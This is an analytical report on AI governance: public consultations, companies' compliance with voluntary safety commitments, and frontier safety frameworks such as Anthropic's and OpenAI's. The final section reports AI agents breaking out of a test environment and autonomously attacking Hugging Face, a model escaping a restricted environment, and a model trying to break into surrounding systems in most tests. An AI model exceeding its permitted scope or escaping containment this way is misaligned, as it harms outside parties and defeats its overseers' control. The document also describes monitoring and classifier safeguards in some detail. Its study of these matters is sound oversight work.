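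Even the bans had other supporters. The expert group had already recommended one on mass scoring, and members of the European Parliament were pressing for limits on facial recognition. Among individual citizens who replied, 55% wanted biometric identification banned in public places, compared with 4% of businesses. But the Commission proposed banning only live identification by police, with exceptions for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and tracing people suspected of serious crimes.

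Of Metzinger's red lines, the Commission proposed banning government scoring of citizens but excluded military AI, including autonomous weapons, from the law. EU lawmakers later required human rights impact assessments for some high-risk uses. Groups that had failed to get this requirement from the Commission in 2021 could still argue for it in Parliament.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House science office asked for comments from 6 February to 15 March and received 10,068. It had not published a draft, so researchers have no earlier version to compare with the final plan.

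Individuals submitted about 93% of the comments, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Most of these individual comments were very short and hostile to AI, and around 95% concerned copyright. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from all the comments.

Companies asked for different things. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used AI to classify the rest. OpenAI, Meta and several venture capital firms wanted light regulation. OpenAI also asked for federal law to displace state law, which is known as preemption. Microsoft and IBM preferred rules that varied with the risk of each use, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to require national security tests of powerful models.

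The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 comments that the IAPP attributed to organisations. The plan took up common requests for AI education, retraining, data centres, a larger electricity supply and a continuing role for NIST. It left out guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, all of which many organisations had requested. It also gave high priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

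Copyright is the clearest case in which a large number of comments did not change the text. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright, but the plan did not mention it. The president was aware of the issue, since he argued when announcing the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation.

The agreement between the plan and its commenters is harder to interpret, because the January order had already made American "dominance" in AI the goal and the administration might have backed data centres without any comments. The IAPP also treats the plan's pressure on states with strict AI laws as a departure from the comments, yet Carvão and colleagues found that OpenAI and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm, had asked for federal law to override state rules. That request may have been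 rare among the 755 organisations but still have come from a few that officials take seriously.

A later academic study, *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), found that the plan mainly reflected private-sector priorities, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. This overlap does not establish that business comments produced the plan, because companies and the administration already agreed on much of it.

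### What respondents can move

Respondents are most likely to succeed when they ask for a small change. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US regulations with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Among the obligations that drew the most comments, Fan and Yao found that organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those that the EPA only reworded and 57% of those that it changed in substance.

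Clarifications can be worth a lot of money to a company. In the EU consultation, businesses' main complaint was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear. That definition decides whether a product faces the strict duties.

Evidence and allies seem to help commenters more than a large number of comments does. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations, and earlier research in which mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Coalitions also do better when they bring in more members of Congress, according to *Policy Influence*, but legislators side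 disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

It is much harder to change the kind of rule that officials have decided to write. US courts add to the difficulty by requiring a final regulation to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that departs too far from its draft must ask for comments again. Someone who wants a different approach therefore needs to reach officials before they publish a draft, when there is often no public invitation to comment. The White Paper invited comments at that early stage, and the bans came after it. The US request in 2025 was also early, but the president had already set the direction, and comments about copyright or guardrails did not change it.

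## Did AI companies keep the promises they made to governments?

Unlike a reply to a consultation, a voluntary commitment is a written promise that outsiders can compare with what the company later does. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have done this for the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 in particular. Companies kept many of these commitments, but there is little public evidence that they kept some of the more demanding ones.

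### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Under their terms, the promises last until regulations cover the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". The US government still tests frontier models by agreement with companies rather than under a law, so the promises appear to remain in force.

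The scope of the White House commitments changed slightly between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders might never release a model it covered. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check. They scored all sixteen signatories on documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They took 30 excerpts from the eight promises and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. For example, one sentence in the seventh promise became four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it did what the excerpt described, and 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. Two researchers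 separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The table lists the eight promises in shortened form, with the results for the highest- and lowest-scoring companies. The promises come from the White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces.

| Promise | Indicators | OpenAI | Apple | Average of 16 companies |
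|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with outside experts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 23% |
| Help outsiders find and report weaknesses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 34% |
| Let users know when audio or images come from AI | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
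| Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 2 | 0 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 4 | 53% |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83%. It lost one mark because the researchers found no programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak the weights. It lost two more because its documents did not adequately report its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. It lost the other two on whether it gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, and whether it helped citizens understand AI. Apple scored four out of 30, or 13%.

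Every indicator counts equally, so the promise on public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than twice the weight of the one on red-teaming. Weighting each promise equally instead changes the scores little, giving OpenAI 85%, Apple 11% and the average company 49%.

Anthropic came second with 80%, ahead of Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These five and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The average for all 16 companies is 53% in the detailed results and 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

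The scores for securing model weights contain a larger discrepancy. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, while the detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers list among the eleven but credit with all three indicators in the detailed scores. On either figure, companies showed less evidence of keeping this promise than any other.

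The 92% score for marking AI content overstates how well the companies did, because half of the sixteen did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of those received full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. Many of them follow a shared industry standard for recording where a picture came from, and six sit on the steering committee of the group behind it.

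### What the scores leave out

Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another promise may have kept it without publishing the evidence. But even on weight security, where secrecy is easiest to defend, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues infer that the others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

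The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step above a minimum, even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI earned all four marks for sharing information, partly because it had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time, access to its models. But in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The score and the answer are consistent because the companies had promised only to "work toward information sharing",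 which a company can do without ever having to report a particular incident.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, about three quarters, and Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the promises as a main cause of disagreement. Companies sometimes rated themselves more favourably than the researchers did. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models counted as sharing information, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

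An earlier check used different evidence and reached similar conclusions. In July 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, companies had taken steps on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but she found less sign of progress on information sharing, flaw reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

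None of this shows that the promises changed anything, since the early signatories that scored high may have been more careful companies to begin with. Apple's low score may also partly reflect how late it signed, only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen organisations promised the British and South Korean governments, among other things, that they would each publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA, the companies would define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below it and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model that they could not make safe enough. They would also explain whether governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. The text also repeats the substance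 of the White House promises, extending them to companies outside the United States such as Mistral in France and Naver in South Korea.

Four more companies signed later. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the companies that have published a framework. The table follows that list as of December 2025.

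| Status | Signed at Seoul | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices. The list had barely changed since March 2025, a month after the deadline, when METR still marked xAI's framework as a draft. Companies that missed the deadline did not catch up over the following nine months.

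The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged the signatories more harshly, using a tracker that checked their actions against every component of the promise. In February 2025 it found that most of the original sixteen had fallen short, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta passes METR's simpler test because it had published a framework, but a company can publish a framework on time and still leave out some of what it promised to include.

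METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how much the companies' frameworks differed. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set none, although the Seoul text allowed them to define intolerable risk in other ways. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

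By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and chose reviewers who largely share its concerns, but anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. This is an objection to the institute's grades and doesn't explain the missing framework, because the Seoul text has no exemption for open models. Mistral might argue that most of the promises don't apply to it because it has no frontier model, but it did agree to the deadline.

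The Seoul promise probably had some effect of its own. Anthropic already had a framework, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its first framework to December 2023, so neither company needed Seoul to get started. But most of the other signatories had no such document when they signed. xAI published a draft, which suggests that it wanted to have something to show by the deadline.

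Later improvements are harder to credit to the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that legislators have begun to write these frameworks into reporting requirements. A company that revises its framework in 2026 may therefore be preparing for a law. Companies also published their frameworks well before fully implementing them. The Future of Life Institute, relying partly on the companies' own answers, lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

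### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can finish writing a framework, but it has to report on its models again at every launch. Wang and colleagues gave Google six of the seven marks for public reporting, based on evidence available at the end of 2024. Three months after that date, Google released its most capable model without a safety report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company did not publish a model card, where it normally describes a model's safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and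 that a card would follow when the model went into full production. But according to TIME, Google had already made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users.

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document that reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

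In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was among those that had checked the model.

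Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. Nolan and Kahn point to commitments from the White House, the G7 and Seoul to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations. None of the passages they quote sets a deadline, so Google could say that it had reported, only later than people expected. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because a model that anyone can use exposes the public to whatever risks it has.

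Google's position looks worse on outside testing. The eighth paragraph of the Seoul text commits companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether British or American officials had tested the model. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaigners' background paper for the letter, calls this an explicit violation. Google did not give TIME an answer until August, when it named three outside companies and said it had also shared the model with the UK institute, but only after the release. The Seoul text recommends that companies consider external evaluations "as appropriate", so giving officials the model late was probably not a breach, but going five months without an explanation is much harder to reconcile with the eighth paragraph.

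PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Its British director said it had picked Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool in February 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report for it at the end of August. Critics said Meta's model card for Llama 4 lacked detail.

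### The election accord and the G7 questionnaire

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting and labelling fake audio, video and images of candidates and officials, and to tell the public about their policies. They did not promise to remove every fake, and the accord set no penalty or common measure of success. An election without a damaging deepfake would not show that the companies had kept their promises, because there may have been no attempt to spread one.

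The G7 governments did more to standardise reporting. In October 2023 they issued the Hiroshima process code, a voluntary set of eleven commitments for developers of advanced AI. Wang and colleagues say companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House promises, although Nolan and Kahn count Google among those that agreed to comply. Since February 2025 developers have been able to answer a long questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes every submission in full.

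Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute follows, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive answers to the questionnaire by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which also have their headquarters in G7 countries, had not. The remaining three are Chinese. Companies that respond are easier to compare because they answer the same questions, but each describes its own work.

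### Cheap promises and costly ones

All sixteen White House signatories received credit for joining a safety forum simply by belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up. Every signatory except Apple described unsuitable uses for its model, which may also protect a seller from complaints. Far fewer showed that they had kept promises that required them to spend money or give outsiders access. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only they showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House list.

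Cost does not fully explain which promises companies kept. None of the sixteen companies earned the mark for helping citizens to understand AI, which a large company could fund from its publicity budget. Filling in the G7 questionnaire also costs little, yet three of the six eligible companies in the institute's index had not done it. Pressure may matter as much as cost. The White House had invited chief executives to Washington before the July announcement, but a company loses little by ignoring the questionnaire.

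The promise that could hurt a company's business most is perhaps the one to hold back a model whose risks it cannot control, since the company might have to give up a product while rivals sell theirs. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text gives them some room for this, because it lets signatories change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

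Specific wording mainly helped outsiders see which companies had failed to keep their promises. Anyone could identify the eight of the twenty Seoul signatories that had no framework of the promised kind in December 2025. It is hard to say what would break a promise to "work toward" sharing information, so a count of kept promises will tend to favour the vague ones. The evidence is too thin to show whether precise wording also made companies more likely to comply, since the most precise promise, to publish a framework, was also fairly easy to keep.

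A precisely worded commitment can also leave some models out. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Both versions of the White House text covered only models more powerful than the existing best, so OpenAI had a good argument that it owed no report.

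## Have companies' own safety frameworks changed how models are developed?

Most of the companies that signed at Seoul have published a frontier safety framework. A framework affects development only if it makes a company take a step that it would otherwise have skipped or delayed. Companies have described two fairly clear cases of this, one about biological weapons in 2025 and one about hacking in 2026. Over the same period, several companies weakened the most demanding part of their frameworks, the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

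### From threshold to decision

A framework works by an if-then rule: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Officials recommended this approach early on in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, and added that companies should be prepared to pause if the protections were missing. The rule has four parts:

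1. A capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. A test of whether a model has reached it. Companies use sets of questions, attempts by experts and sometimes laboratory trials with human volunteers.
3. A required safeguard, such as a filter on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights.
4. A decision on whether the safeguard is good enough for training or release to go ahead.

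Frameworks differ in how early safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model rated "High", and for one rated "Critical" it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The company writes all four parts itself, and its tests can easily make a model look safer than it is. If testers don't get the model's best performance, they may conclude that it falls short of a threshold it has reached. In the change log for its framework, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, and that it finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It also lengthened the interval between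 tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

### The biological weapons threshold

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023 and grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". The company's models at the time needed only the second level, ASL-2. A model that could help people create biological weapons would need ASL-3, which has one standard for products and another for security. The product standard is aimed mainly at attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons.

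In October 2024, before it had put ASL-3 into effect for any model, Anthropic described the protections it was building. Access controls would vary by type of user, so a vetted safety tester could get a less restricted model. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each request, and each reply as the main model wrote it, so the system could cut off an answer partway through. A slower check would then look for anything the classifiers had missed, with a model that is cheap to run passing suspicious conversations to a stronger one. If someone got around these protections, staff would retrain the classifiers to catch the new method. More than one person would have to approve access to the model weights, and the company would plant fake weights as bait for thieves.

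Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, acting as though a model had crossed the threshold although it had not established this. Announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had become good enough to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

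Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented case of a framework changing a product. The rule, the plan and the safeguard appeared in that order over about 20 months, and Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Most of the White House commitments lack this kind of explicit link between a promise and a change.

The case still rests mostly on the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built similar filters without a policy. OpenAI took comparable steps in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in its own framework. The two companies acted within weeks of each other, which could mean that both frameworks worked, or that both companies saw the same danger in their models and would have responded to it anyway.

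Anthropic also changed the standard just before applying it. Version 2.2 of the policy, released the same month, widened the group of people that ASL-3 security need not protect against. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Anthropic called the revision minor, though insiders are among the people best placed to steal a model.

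The safeguards mostly changed the systems and rules around the model. Classifiers screen what passes between the model and its users, and the security rules govern Anthropic's staff and computers. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it trained a less capable model or gave up a release because of the biology threshold. A count of blocked requests would not show whether the safeguards had stopped anyone from making a weapon.

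### What Anthropic counts as success and failure

In February 2026, after almost two and a half years under its policy, Anthropic published an assessment of it. The company counts the ASL-3 safeguards as a success and says it put them in place at reasonable cost. It also credits the policy with influencing others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, some companies built similar biology classifiers, and legislators in several places began to require such frameworks.

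The thresholds did not produce the agreement about risk that Anthropic had hoped for. The company had expected to persuade governments and competitors to act too by showing them evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. But it could not say with confidence that a model had crossed one, so its case was weak. US politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules had made little progress.

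Anthropic left its highest safety levels largely undefined in 2023, intending to fill them in later. It came to believe that some of what they implied was impossible for a single company. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-step scale for protecting model weights, and the top step is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND says that this is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

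An ambiguous test matters much more when the safeguard is expensive. Anthropic could act early at the biology threshold because it could afford the classifiers. If the safeguard had been a halt to training, the same uncertainty would have given the company a reason to decide that the threshold was still some way off.

Anthropic's older policy included a threshold for automated AI research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the resulting risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a new policy without the threshold.

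### Version 3.0

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the new policy with the older one. The views are their own, and the table follows their comparison.

| Subject | Older policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Promise removed |
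| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
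| Reporting | Documents on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering overall risk |
| Plans | Broad standards for future levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at similar cost. Risk Reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, which matters because a model can cause harm before release. They also include the company's reasons for continuing. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

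Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause commitment is that its rivals would not stop. If it paused alone, it says, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, so the total risk might be higher than if it had carried on. Anthropic also argues that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

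The Opus 4.6 decision fits this second argument, but it also fits a less flattering one, that Anthropic moved a threshold as its models approached it. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work even though the policy didn't require one, because it had promised such reports for future models when it launched Opus 4.5. The Risk Reports extend that practice, but they don't include the old duty to show that risks are acceptable, which is now a recommendation that the industry provide a "strong argument".

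How much the company gave up depends partly on a footnote that already made its older commitment conditional on what competitors did. Even the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. Many readers still took the commitment as binding and, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic did not correct them.

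Critics still see a loss. A company that has publicly promised to pause damages its reputation if it goes ahead without adequate safeguards. If it does pause, it signals danger in a way that is hard to dismiss, because it has to give something up to do so. A company is unlikely to achieve the same effect by publishing a Risk Report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release. Many companies also modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could copy the weaker promise without copying the reports.

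Williams and Freund shared these worries and at first viewed the update rather negatively, but became more positive on closer reading. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, keep the promise to pause but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and say why. They prefer the last, since a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk when they added a lot. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought a pause likely. If people inside the company also thought it unlikely, the commitment can't have influenced development much while it lasted.

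Their approval is limited because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out in its reports, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They would have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. They also thought a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation that could solve it. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

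Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but did not require it to. It also clarified that the threshold for automated research refers to progress in AI as a whole, not the productivity of individual researchers. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

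### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index assessed nine companies more broadly, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside reviewers graded the companies from A+ to F. Each reviewer graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

Anthropic got the top overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, although the index's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The leading companies did somewhat better on their safety frameworks alone, with a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI, a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta.

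The reviewers' most serious finding about frameworks was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. OpenAI's revised framework let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled a commitment from earlier versions, and the reviewers thought Meta had also retreated. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also complained that companies rarely express thresholds in numbers, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

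Anthropic and its critics largely agree that each company is reluctant to stop while others continue. Anthropic concludes that a promise to stop alone is unrealistic and might do harm, while its critics conclude that if every company makes its promise depend on the others, none will ever have to stop. They disagree about whether one company's pause would put pressure on its rivals or let them get ahead, and no company has yet paused long enough to test this.

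A panel further from the institute's own views might have graded less harshly, but the finding on pause pledges is based mainly on the published versions of the frameworks. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It also told Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everybody. The second objection applies to company frameworks in general, and a supporter of regulation could share it.

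Meanwhile, the leading companies became more willing to discuss a pause organised by others. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The institute noted that such a pause would depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and that the statements did not specify what would start or end it.

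### OpenAI's pauses

By the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down on their own. The table lists the main slowdowns of 2026 and whether a framework called for them.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason given | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of training on its latest models | Its agents had attacked another company | No |
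| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on its Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Yes |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Both of the above | Partly |
| From 20 September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model had escaped a restricted environment | No |
| November to January | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | No |

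The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills when they broke out of the testing environment and autonomously attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately halted research in which models could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety work as well.

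OpenAI's framework had not prevented the attack, partly because the agents did their damage during an internal test. The framework required safeguards only before release unless a model was rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. The company later said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have stopped the agents. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all internal work in which models used tools, and that it now needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

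Astra is a better example of the framework in use. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

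These measures affected the training process. OpenAI isolated the computers that ran Astra's code, limited the model's access to networks, and extended monitoring to all of its tool use. The monitoring system reads signals from inside the model at every step and passes anything suspicious to slower, more powerful checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over hacking.

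OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had combined previously unknown flaws to take over a computer when its browser opened a file. By then, OpenAI had restarted the large training run and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used scenarios based on the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The public release began within days, about a month after the first warning.

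The framework probably contributed to this. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before Astra existed, and it acted the day after its tests raised the possibility. But the Hugging Face attack was already pushing OpenAI towards the same controls, and its August statement cites both the attack and the test results as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI also ran most of the tests that persuaded it to resume.

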